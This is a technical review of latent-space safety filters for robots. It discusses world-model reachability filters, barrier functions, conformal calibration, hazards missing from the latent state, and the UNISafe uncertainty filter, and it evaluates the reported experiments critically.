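The difference appeared much larger when the planner chose the actions. The planner reached 74% of the reachable goals with the full-state filter but only 39% with the filter that used the world model's latent state, mostly because that filter stopped it on the way. The latent state did not represent the block, although the block was visible in the images. Using a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels raised the share of goals reached to 72%. The filter with this encoder also rejected 16% of safe actions, fewer than the full-state filter did, so the full-state filter was not the best possible.

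Contacts ended 48% of episodes without a filter, 3% with the full-state filter, 4% with the filter using the world model's latent state and 7% with the one using the separate encoder. The 2% bound concerns outcomes in the simulator, which is more than a guarantee relative to the model, but it does not apply to these episodes. It assumes hazards like those in the calibration data, which came from random pushes, and Mootz and colleagues leave an extension to the planner's own pushes for future work.

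### When the world model has missing experience

Nakamura and colleagues also trained a world model on data in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter marked states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. In this case, the incomplete model made the filter too cautious, which reduces performance but does not cause collisions.

Missing data can make such a filter too cautious when the data lack a way of escaping, as the car data did, but the filter allows too much when the data lack a way of failing. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge the second problem as a limitation and say that the training data must contain some unsafe behaviour. For the experiment with sweets, they collected 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill.

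### Falling blocks and spilled sweets

In a simulated task, a robot arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged only the last image, at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

The base policy was a DreamerV3 agent whose reward included a penalty for toppling blocks. Nakamura and colleagues also trained SQRL for comparison, a filter that estimates the discounted risk of a future violation and overrides actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. SQRL used the same world model and failure classifier, so the comparison tests the reachability objective rather than the quality of the model. Each row covers 50 rollouts.

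| Filter | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter had 10 violations, one fewer than the stricter SQRL filter. Even the drop from 18 violations to 10 is not conclusive, since two equally safe policies would differ by that much about one time in ten. The latent filter's main advantage over SQRL was that the arm still finished the task.

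Nakamura and colleagues do not explain what caused the ten remaining violations. The model may have mispredicted the blocks, the classifier may have missed a fall, the predicted value may have been too high, or the fallback policy may have failed after the filter intervened correctly. Recording the predicted value before each fall would have distinguished some of these possibilities.

The experiments with a real arm used a bag of Skittles and a different world model, DINO-WM. It combines a fixed, pretrained image encoder with a transformer that predicts a single next latent state, so the equation no longer has an expectation. Any randomness in how the Skittles move becomes prediction error. The training data were 1,300 trajectories, including the 150 spills, and labelling them by hand took about two and a half hours.

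Nakamura and colleagues wanted a policy that reliably attempts something dangerous, so they trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With the bag open, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, a reported reduction of 63.6%. Three of the four spills with the filter were of a single Skittle, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. A policy trained on careful demonstrations spilled one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

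The paper gives no cause for the four spills either, but a further test suggests what can go wrong. Nakamura and colleagues replayed one known unsafe motion with bags that were not in the model's training data. The filter still prevented spills when they changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and contain sweets of different weights. With the Classic bag, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it.

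Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as bags, but the transition model could not predict how they would move. A change of appearance alone did no harm, which fits this explanation, but it is still a hypothesis because they did not compare predicted with actual latent states for the M&Ms. UNISafe, a later filter from the same group, treats unfamiliar predictions as unsafe.

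### Latent control barrier functions

The switching rule does nothing until the last moment, then replaces the whole action. It stops a robot each time it tries to lift a bag of sweets by the wrong end, so the sweets don't spill but the robot never lifts the bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) replaces the switch with a gradual correction.

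A control barrier function $B$ is positive on a set of safe states, and from each of them some action satisfies

$$B(f(s,a)) \ge \alpha B(s), \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ and a current value of 0.5, the next value must be at least 0.45, and the one after that at least 0.405. The value can approach zero but never cross it. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the task policy's proposed action. An exact safety value from reachability analysis can serve as $B$, so in an exact model the new rule keeps the old guarantee and only changes how early and how strongly the filter intervenes.

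A learned safety value turned out to be a poor barrier function for two reasons. First, a failure classifier jumps from "safe" to "failure" and is nearly flat elsewhere, so the value barely changes until it is too late and doesn't show which actions are slightly safer. Nakamura and colleagues therefore penalise steep slopes in the classifier, using the same yes-or-no labels. Second, the value network learned mainly from the fallback policy's actions, but the filter has to use it to evaluate the task policy's. To correct this, Nakamura and colleagues fill half of the training data with imagined rollouts of the task policy.

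The case for a smooth classifier rests on a theorem. Let $L_\ell$ limit how steeply the margin can change with the state, and $L_f$ how much one step of the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. Then the steepness of the value function satisfies

$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\Big\{1,\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\} \quad \text{if } \gamma L_f < 1 .$$

Nakamura and colleagues use a $\gamma$ of 0.995, so the condition allows the dynamics to stretch distances between latent states by about 0.5% per step. They concede that a learned latent space is not guaranteed to stay within this limit, and that contacts between objects can make $L_f$ large. The theorem concerns only the smoothness of the value function, not whether its values are correct.

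On the real arm, they ran 60 trials per method from three starting positions, with a policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grasps:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching rule | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The arm never spilled anything with any of the filters, but the unfiltered policy spilled in only 37 of the 60 trials. A filter that failed in 8% of such dangerous trials would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 37 of them without a spill. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lift, the filter trained without the task policy's rollouts spilled in 20% of trials.

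The switching filter predicts the next latent state before it decides, whereas the barrier filter uses the value network to score each candidate action directly. The barrier filter can evaluate up to 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds only because it skips the prediction. Running the world model for every candidate ran out of memory at 50. The guarantee therefore depends at run time on what the value network has learned about the world model. The network's estimates are likely to be best near the task policy that supplied the training rollouts, so there is less reason to trust them with a different policy. Nakamura and colleagues say that the learned parts preclude formal guarantees.

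Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, derive conditions under which a barrier function in latent space keeps the real system safe. Suppose, in continuous time, that the model's predicted velocity of the latent state is wrong by at most $e$ everywhere, that the barrier changes by at most $L$ per unit of latent distance, and that in the model the barrier never falls faster than $\kappa$ times its own value. In the real system, the barrier can then drop below zero by at most $Le/\kappa$. With $L = 1$, $e = 0.02$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a margin of 0.04 covers the model error.

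That margin covers only what the latent state represents. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) adds a second margin, $D$, for how much safety can vary among real states that the encoder maps to the same latent state. If the barrier value never exceeds the true safety of a chosen reference state in each such group, true safety stays above $-(Le/\kappa + D)$. A designer who raises the barrier by both margins, and checks that it still satisfies its condition, gets a guarantee about the real system. But $e$ and $D$ are worst cases over all states that the system can reach, and neither is known for the filters used in the tasks with sweets and blocks. Lutkus and colleagues list latent reachability among methods that work well in practice without such guarantees.

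### A constraint given as an image

The filters described above each learn one fixed definition of failure. AnySafe lets a person specify the failure at run time with an image. In its main experiment, a robot arm sweeps chocolates across a table, and the user supplies an image showing chocolates where they should not end up.

Agrawal and colleagues replace the classifier with a measure of similarity between the current latent state and an encoded picture of the forbidden outcome. Raw similarity works badly because the latent state also represents much that is irrelevant to the constraint. In the car simulation, a filter based on it classified 48% of unsafe states as safe. They therefore train a small extra network so that similarity reflects distances between the car's positions, or between the objects on the table. The value function also takes the picture as input, and any image from the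 training data can serve as the forbidden outcome during training.

Conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold from pairs of images that people or a simulator have labelled as close enough to count as failure. For the car, it guarantees that at least 99.5% of new pairs of this kind will fall inside the failure set, provided they are exchangeable with the calibration pairs. This statistical guarantee, which the earlier filters lacked, covers one component of the filter, the recognition of failures.

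However, the filter applies the threshold to the value function, and the guarantee does not cover that step. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the step is harmless if the value function is exact, and otherwise assume that its errors are marginal. In their results, 99.5% of failures were recognised, but the fallback policy kept the car safe from only 92.4% of the starts where a collision was avoidable. A filter that used the true state, and could also adapt to different obstacle positions, kept it safe from 98.8%.

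AnySafe's tabletop test replayed 30 sweeping motions towards different forbidden regions. With AnySafe, the objects came within the threshold distance of the forbidden region less than 2% of the time. Three filters with fixed regions did worse, because a new picture often showed a region that none of them covered. When the forbidden region lay between two of the fixed ones, no filter flagged it.

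The user can also adjust how cautious the filter is without retraining. Asking for 99% recall instead of 90% made the arm stop further from the forbidden region. But not every image can serve as a constraint. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the image was included in the world model's training, and they need detailed labels of object positions to train the similarity measure. A user can therefore forbid a new place for the chocolates, but not a kind of failure that the measure was never trained to recognise, such as a chocolate breaking.

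## Hazards that the latent state does not represent

A warehouse robot is about to drive one metre along an aisle. The floor may be clear, or there may be a thin power cable across it that the wheels would crush without slowing the robot. If the encoder records only the robot's position and speed, both situations get the same latent state.

If two situations produce the same latent state, any deterministic filter that works from that state must treat them alike. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two situations, $E$ the camera and encoder together, and $r(z,u)$ the filter's decision about action $u$ in latent state $z$. If $E(x) = E(x')$, then $r(E(x),u) = r(E(x'),u)$ for every action $u$. Suppose a robot reaches the same spot 100 times, and 10 of those times there is a cable that the latent state does not represent. If the filter accepts an action that would crush the cable, the robot crushes 10 cables.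 If it refuses the action, the robot stops needlessly 90 times. Deciding by coin toss would only trade one mistake for the other, giving about 5 crushed cables and 45 needless stops.

A better dynamics model does not help detect a hazard that the latent state does not represent, such as a cable. The robot moves the same way with or without the cable, so a model could predict the robot's position and speed perfectly and still give no warning. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian point out that safety values and barrier functions depend on the same latent state and action. Ensemble disagreement does too.

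Memory helps if an earlier image showed the hazard and the latent state retained it. But Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian prove that in some systems even the full history of latent states and actions is not enough to distinguish a safe run from an unsafe one. They also give an example in which a cart balances a pole on a four-metre track and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Two runs that start with the cart at different positions and speeds produce identical latent histories and identical model errors, but the cart runs off one end of the track after 1.8 seconds in the first run and off the opposite end after 9 seconds in the second.

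Lutkus and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a latent value as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. In the aisle example, this rule produces the filter that always refuses.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this confusion state aliasing and names three causes: the observation lacks the information, the model loses it in compression, or the model fails to combine past observations correctly. A different encoder might keep information that the current one loses, but it cannot restore information that the images never contained.

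### Hazards missing from the image

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy used a real robot arm to study missing sensor information. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter had to keep the wax below 72 °C. A colour camera shows the wax melting but not its temperature, which an infrared camera measures. They trained one Dreamer-style world model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images. The training data came from 180 recorded lifts, which they labelled automatically using the infrared images.

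The controller under test left the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it used both cameras, but failed in 17 when it used only the colour camera.

The colour-only filter did intervene, on average well before the limit, but its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was. In a test on recorded data, the colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of sequences, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. In one sequence, the arm lifted the pan and the colour-only model still predicted overheating. These errors may explain the fallback policy's behaviour, because a policy that learns inside the model has little reason to lift the pan if lifting and waiting both look unsafe.

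In a simulated version, a vehicle heated up inside a hot region, but colour images showed the damage only after the vehicle left. A filter that used only colour images learned to stop the vehicle inside the region, where it overheated without the images ever showing the damage. A filter that also used infrared images drove the vehicle out in time.

Kim and colleagues propose a measure of how much an observation $X$ reveals about the safety label $Y$. It is the mutual information

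$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains once the observation is known. Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes. They estimate a lower bound on it by training a linear classifier on the encoder's output. For the wax, the result was 0.22 with colour images, 0.80 with infrared and 0.85 with both. Accuracy partly hid this gap. The colour classifier was right 87% of the time because most examples were safe, but its average accuracy over the two classes was only 63%.

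Because the classifier uses the encoder's output, a low score could also mean that the encoder discarded something visible. The design of the wax task makes it more likely that the images lacked the information. In a less controlled task, engineers could train a new classifier directly on the images to distinguish between these causes.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The information score stayed low, at 0.15, since the colour images still did not show the temperature. But the F1 score for predicting which action sequences were safe rose from 0.90 to 0.94. The filter took over earlier, and at more variable temperatures, than the one with an infrared camera. The fallback policy seems to have learned what to do from the extra training signal, but not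 when it was needed.

*PIGDreamer*, which also uses extra information during training, makes the stronger claim that agents trained without such information underestimate risk. Its theorem compares the highest values attainable with and without access to the true state, so it does not establish that an agent underestimates the risk of the policy it actually runs. The expected cost of a fixed policy is an average over the hidden states and has no built-in bias in either direction.

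### A visible failure that comes too late

In Kim and colleagues' other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera showed a spill once it had happened, and the information score was 0.96. But the images did not show whether the bottle was full, so the model could not reliably predict a spill. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap and the problem with the wax an estimation gap. In 50 runs with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper predicted such a low probability for only one such movement.

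They corrected the overoptimism with conformal prediction, using 50 recorded spills to set each filter's threshold so that it would accept at most about 12% of movements that cause a spill. The colour-only filter then had to reject any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could allow up to 24%. In new runs with a full bottle, the arm spilled rice 7 times out of 50 with each filter, close to the target.

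Pouring from an empty bottle is harmless. The filter with touch allowed it in 60% of runs and the colour-only filter in 18%. Calibration had made the two filters equally safe, but the colour-only filter had to block many more harmless movements because it had less information.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes another response, robust optimisation against uncertain transitions in latent space. It reports that this improved safety even in a deterministic system, where the uncertainty came from partial observability and the model's approximations. Robust optimisation can work for rice, because a spill eventually changes the latent state and the training data contain examples of spills. It would not work for the cable if the damage leaves the latent state unchanged.

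### Hazards missing only from the latent state

An encoder can also discard information that the camera captures. *Dreaming* (2020) reports this problem, called "object vanishing", for Dreamer on robot-arm tasks with small objects. A version of Dreamer trained without reconstructing images did better on those tasks, but not on tasks where the important objects were large.

A latent state learned without a decoder can still omit information the controller needs. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict the next latent state without reconstructing images. Some systems have one part that settles by itself and another that diverges unless a controller corrects it. If the first part evolves independently of the second, an encoder can keep only the first, and the model can still predict the next latent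 state perfectly. A standard extra loss, which spreads latent states out so that they do not all become identical, does not prevent this.

Toso and colleagues add a loss that makes the model reconstruct a sequence's actions from its first and last latent states. For linear systems, they prove that perfect reconstruction forces the encoder to keep everything the actions can influence within the sequence. In a cart-pole task with camera images, adding the loss raised a linear controller's success rate from 0% to 100% over ten trials. Planners that searched through predicted rollouts mostly succeeded without the loss, so the original latent states still held some useful information.

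The theorem does not protect against hazards that the agent cannot move. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian used this kind of world model, including the new loss, in their ball-in-a-maze experiment, where the actions cannot move the block.

Their most direct evidence that the latent state left out the block comes from 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair had the same ball position, ball velocity and proposed action, but the block was in a different place, so the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. In the world model's latent space, the two scenes were typically about 100,000 times closer together than hazardous scenes from different pairs. The filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. It was therefore wrong about one scene in every pair, as expected from the argument about the cable.

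### Measuring the overlap

Real latent states are continuous, so two recorded situations almost never share exactly the same one. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, they define the overlap as

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose one cell contains 90 safe transitions and 10 hazards, and another contains 60 safe transitions and no hazards. The overlap is 90/150, or 60%.

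This is also the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can reject if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter must reject every cell that contains a recorded hazard, including the cell's safe transitions, but it can accept all other cells.

The overlap is easier to use than the margin $D$ for variation among real states with the same latent state, because it needs only labelled transitions and $D$ requires the true state. But it depends heavily on the choice of cells. Replacing the 10 hazards in the example with a single one would leave the overlap at 60%. The maze experiment had 900 cells for 96,000 training transitions, about one in six of them hazardous, so an average cell contained about 18 hazards and a high overlap is unsurprising. When Mootz and colleagues doubled the number of latent clusters from 100 to 200, the overlap of the world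 model's latent space fell from about 97% to 85%. The overlap is therefore more useful for comparing encoders on the same data than as an absolute figure.

The experiment compared three designs, all of which received the same images and the ball's position and velocity. The first uses the planner latent, which comes from a world model trained without safety labels. The second uses a jointly trained latent, which comes from the same kind of model with an added loss for predicting the labels. The third uses a safety latent from a separate encoder that learned only from safety labels, while the planner still uses the original world model.

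### What calibration guarantees

Each filter uses a classifier that assigns a risk score $s(z,u)$ and refuses an action if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. To set $\tau$ for a permitted miss rate $\delta$, Mootz and colleagues sort the scores of $n$ held-out hazards and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$. Their theorem then guarantees

$$\Pr\big(s(z,u) < \tau \;\big|\; \text{the action is a hazard}\big) \le \delta$$

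on these premises:

1. The action starts from a recoverable state, from which braking would avoid contact.
2. The encoder and the classifier were fixed before anyone looked at the calibration hazards.
3. The scores of the new hazard and the calibration hazards are exchangeable.
4. There are at least $1/\delta - 1$ calibration hazards, which is 49 for a miss rate of 2%.

If the environment is also deterministic, and the brake depends only on the current state and brings the ball safely to rest, then each filtered step has a probability of at most $\delta$ of leaving the recoverable states. This bound applies to a single step, so even if every premise held, a planner that proposed ten hazardous actions in an episode could have up to a 20% chance that the filter would let at least one through.

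The theorem does not require an accurate world model or an informative latent state. It holds for every encoder, but the number of refusals differs. With $\delta$ at 2%, the results on test data were:

| Latent state | Overlap | Scene pairs separated | All hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 96–97% | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
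| Safety | 44–46% | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters missed about 2% of hazards, but the one using the safety latent refused about half as many safe actions as the others. The difference was larger at a stricter miss rate of 0.2%, where the filter using the planner latent refused 67% of safe actions, the one using the jointly trained latent refused 64%, and the one using the safety latent refused 28%. At a miss rate of 20%, all three refused about 4%.

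The column for block hazards shows that the planner latent misses 15% of the hazards that exist only because of the block, which is not apparent from the 2% figure. Most hazards involve the walls, so the filter can miss many block hazards and still meet the overall limit. Engineers could calibrate on block hazards alone, and the bound would then apply to those. But the filter would have to refuse more actions wherever a block might stand, because its latent state would still not show whether one was there.

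Refusal rates reflect more than lost information. At the 2% level, a classifier given only the ball's position and velocity refused 56% of safe actions, while one given the planner latent refused 30%, although neither input reveals the block. The planner latent presumably encodes the same facts in a form that a small classifier can use more easily. The scene pairs are better evidence that information is missing, because the two scenes in each pair differ only in the block's position.

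### The case for a separate safety encoder

In the maze, the planner reached far more goals with the separate encoder than with the planner latent, and it reached only 32% of goals with the jointly trained latent. But the separate encoder was not safer overall, since wall contacts ended 6% of its episodes, compared with 1% or fewer for the other two, perhaps partly because the other two stopped the ball so often.

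The experiment does not show that the encoder has to be separate, because the safety encoder differed in other ways too. It had a different architecture and a much smaller latent state (20 numbers instead of 192), and it learned to predict the braking time as well as the label. Mootz and colleagues trained the joint model once, with equal weight on the label loss, and do not report trying a higher weight.

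The cart-pole study by Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian suggests that a shared latent state can work. They added a loss, with a weight of 10, for recovering the cart's position from the latent state. The typical position error fell from 14 centimetres to less than one. An estimated safety bound then left a usable safe region for 29 of 30 encoders, compared with none of the 29 trained without the extra loss. The better encoders had slightly higher dynamics error on average, so selecting encoders for low dynamics error would have favoured the worse ones. All the encoders received the true state as input, which makes the task much easier than learning from images.

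*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides broader but less clear-cut evidence. Tabbara and colleagues trained reachability filters on six image encoders in three simulated tasks, first with the encoder frozen and then with the encoder adjusted using the safety objective. Adjusting the encoder reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. With one encoder, the average number of failure states per episode in a simple driving task fell from 4.96 to 0.60. But in a harder driving task, five of the six filters reached the goal less often after the adjustment. The filters were not calibrated to the same miss rate, so some of the improvement may come from more cautious filters rather than a better latent state.

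Adjusting the encoder also made the existing dynamics model unusable, because that model predicted the old latent states. The adjusted filters therefore evaluated each proposed action directly, without predicting its result. Similarly, the error bound for the safety latent in the maze does not depend on the world model's predictions, but the filter would need another dynamics model to use that latent for imagined rollouts.

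Separate encoders also need labels, which in the maze came from the simulator. About 30,000 of the 180,000 random actions were hazards, and a real robot could not collect such data without many collisions. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) proposes learning a safety representation from all of an agent's own experience. This could reduce the need for separate labelling, but the experience must still include failures. Training an encoder only on labels also gives it no incentive to keep information the labels do not cover. If the warehouse labels recorded collisions but not crushed cables, a separate safety encoder could discard the cable too.

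## UNISafe: treating unfamiliar latent states as unsafe

A safety filter can be wrong even when the latent state records every hazard in view, because the filter also depends on the world model's predictions of what happens next. These predictions are least reliable for events missing from the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that has to avoid a circle and a rectangle. In the training data, the car never enters the rectangle, and the world model predicts that a car driving into it will jump to a safe spot elsewhere. A latent safety filter that learns from such rollouts can treat driving into the rectangle as safe.

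The UNISafe filter counts a prediction as a failure if the model has too little data to support it. It otherwise works like the group's earlier latent safety filter, with a failure classifier, a safety value and a fallback policy.

### Scoring disagreement

UNISafe estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of five small networks (ten for the car), trained on latent states from the finished world model. Each network takes the current latent state and an action and predicts a normal distribution over the next latent state. Seo and colleagues also tried an ensemble of transition models inside the RSSM, as in ActSafe, but found that it gave weaker latent states and less reliable uncertainty estimates. They acknowledge a drawback of using a separate ensemble, since its uncertainty may differ from the world model's own.

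The networks' distributions can be wide because the outcome is partly random, or far apart because the networks had too little data to agree. The Jensen–Rényi divergence isolates the second effect. For $K$ networks with predicted distributions $f_1, \dots, f_K$, the score is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(f_k), \qquad H(f) = -\log \int f(z)^2\, dz .$$

$H$ is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the entropy of the pooled predictions, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. For normal distributions, the score has an exact formula that is fast enough to compute while the robot moves.

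Suppose two networks predict how far a block will slide. One predicts 30 centimetres and the other 40. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the score is 0.69. If each has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the two distributions largely overlap and the score is only 0.12. If both networks predict 30 centimetres with a standard deviation of 10, the score is zero, even though the outcome is uncertain. With $K$ networks, the score is at most $\log K$, about 1.6 for five networks, and it approaches this limit once the predictions no longer overlap. The score therefore indicates whether the networks disagree, but not how large the world model's error is.

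The Jensen–Rényi score depends on the latent state and action that go into a prediction rather than on the predicted state. Seo and colleagues chose this because a hallucinated state, such as the car's safe landing spot, can look ordinary. In one car test, a filter using a detector that judged latent states only by how common they were in the data classified 44% of unsafe states as safe. With the Jensen–Rényi score, the filter classified 5% of them as safe.

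### What the threshold guarantees

UNISafe treats a transition as out-of-distribution if its score exceeds a threshold $\hat\epsilon$, which conformal prediction sets from $N$ held-out runs. For each run, the method finds the score that at most a fraction $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ of the steps exceed. It sorts these $N$ scores and takes the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha_{\text{cal}})(N+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. A new run from the same distribution then satisfies

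$$\Pr\Big(\text{at least } 1-\alpha_{\text{trans}} \text{ of its steps have } u_t \le \hat\epsilon\Big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha_{\text{cal}} .$$

For the real robot, Seo and colleagues used 30 runs and set both fractions to 10%, so the threshold is the 28th smallest score. With probability at least 90%, a new run of the same kind has at most 10% of its steps above the threshold.

This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not the number of unfamiliar transitions the filter misses. If the ensemble gave every transition the same score, the guarantee would still hold even though the filter would never flag anything. Seo and colleagues could not calibrate for missed alarms because they had no labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions.

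The guarantee that familiar data rarely score above the threshold does not justify their conclusion that a transition above it can reliably be classified as out-of-distribution. If 1% of transitions are unfamiliar and all of them exceed the threshold, but 5% of the familiar ones do too, about five in six alarms are false. They acknowledge that a score below the threshold does not make a prediction correct either.

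The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 30 runs, there is about a 4% chance that calibration produces a threshold that fewer than 80% of new runs would satisfy. The calibration scores come from latent states that the encoder computed from real images, but the filter's training applies the threshold to imagined ones. Seo and colleagues call the result a "component-level" assurance and claim no guarantee for the whole filter.

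### Reachability with uncertainty

UNISafe adds the score to the margin function, which is negative in the failure set:

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\hat\epsilon - u)\big\}, \qquad \kappa > 0 .$$

The margin is now negative if the classifier flags the latent state or if the transition that led there was too uncertain. Reinforcement learning in imagination then computes the safety value and the fallback policy as before. Because the safety value depends on the lowest margin along a path, a single unfamiliar step makes the whole path unsafe. The imagined jump out of the rectangle therefore counts as a failure, even though the car lands somewhere safe.

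In the theory, the value function takes both the latent state and the uncertainty as input. The network that Seo and colleagues trained takes only the latent state and an action, so the filter makes two checks at each real step:

1. The ensemble scores the proposed action in the current latent state. If the score is above $\hat\epsilon$, the filter rejects the action.
2. The world model predicts the next latent state, and the value network estimates its safety value. If the value is at or below a small margin $\delta$, the filter also rejects the action.

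When the filter rejects an action, the robot executes the fallback policy's action instead. An extended version stops the robot if the fallback action also scores above the threshold. In a demonstration with a real Jenga tower, the filter kept working when the target block's colour changed, but stopped the robot when the scene looked very different from the training images.

The filter in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* uses UNISafe's uncertainty term to keep its fallback policy from exploiting the model's errors.

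### Experiments with a car and falling blocks

With the simulated car, Seo and colleagues could compare the filter with an exact solution. In one test, they trained the world model on 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered the failure set, so the filter could detect danger only through unfamiliarity. It correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3, where the maximum is 2.3 for ten networks, increased the share of unsafe states classified as safe from 5% to 56%. Calibration found a good threshold in this test, but its guarantee concerns false alarms and does not ensure a good threshold in every case.

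In another test, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the data consisted of 1,000 careful trajectories and 50 random ones. The earlier latent filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe did so for 5%. From 181 difficult starts in which the car faced the obstacle, the earlier filter kept it safe 63% of the time and UNISafe 82%. Over all of the roughly 10,000 feasible starts, the two were almost equal, at 98% and 97%. With 500 random trajectories instead of 50, both filters classified states equally well, so UNISafe helps most where data are scarce. The car results are slightly too favourable because, during training, Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty once the car had left the mapped area.

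In the main simulation, a Franka robot arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three without making the top block fall. The world model was trained on 3,000 safe and unsafe trajectories, and the task policy was a DreamerV3 agent. Each filter was tested from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Failed | Not finished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier latent filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
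| Latent filter with data from successes only | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with a density estimate | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe with the largest predicted variance | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the predicted means | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with Jensen–Rényi divergence | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Seo and colleagues say the Jensen–Rényi version had the lowest failure rate, but the version that used the variance of the predicted means failed slightly less often. That difference could easily be chance, and the variance version left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

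UNISafe intervened more often, which may partly explain why it failed less, but when it intervened also mattered. The version that used the largest predicted variance replaced about as many actions as the Jensen–Rényi version but failed in 25% of runs instead of 20%. Two offline reinforcement-learning methods that lower their value estimates for unfamiliar actions, but do not measure uncertainty, failed in 33% and 41% of runs.

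Since both latent filters can use the same world model, UNISafe's lower failure rate (20%, against 30% for the other filter) is good evidence that overoptimistic predictions in unfamiliar situations caused some of the failures. The world model's average loss over a run also fell from 60 to 43, so UNISafe kept the arm in situations that the model fitted better. Seo and colleagues do not identify whether the remaining failures came from the dynamics, the classifier, the value network or the fallback policy.

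They repeated the test with a task policy that imitates safe demonstrations (a diffusion policy) and with blocks of varying size, weight and friction.

| Task policy and blocks | Failed: no filter | Failed: earlier filter | Failed: UNISafe | Not finished: UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, standard | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Diffusion policy, standard | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| DreamerV3, varied | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
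| Diffusion policy, varied | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

The earlier filter increased failures with the diffusion policy. UNISafe reduced them in every setting, but often left the task unfinished. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also reports this trade-off for conditions that change after training.

A real Franka arm had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data were 480 successful runs, 90 that ended in a collapse and 150 random ones without contact. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. With the earlier filter, the tower collapsed in 41 of the 50 replays (82%), even though they had raised that filter's safety margin. With UNISafe, it collapsed in 4 (8%).

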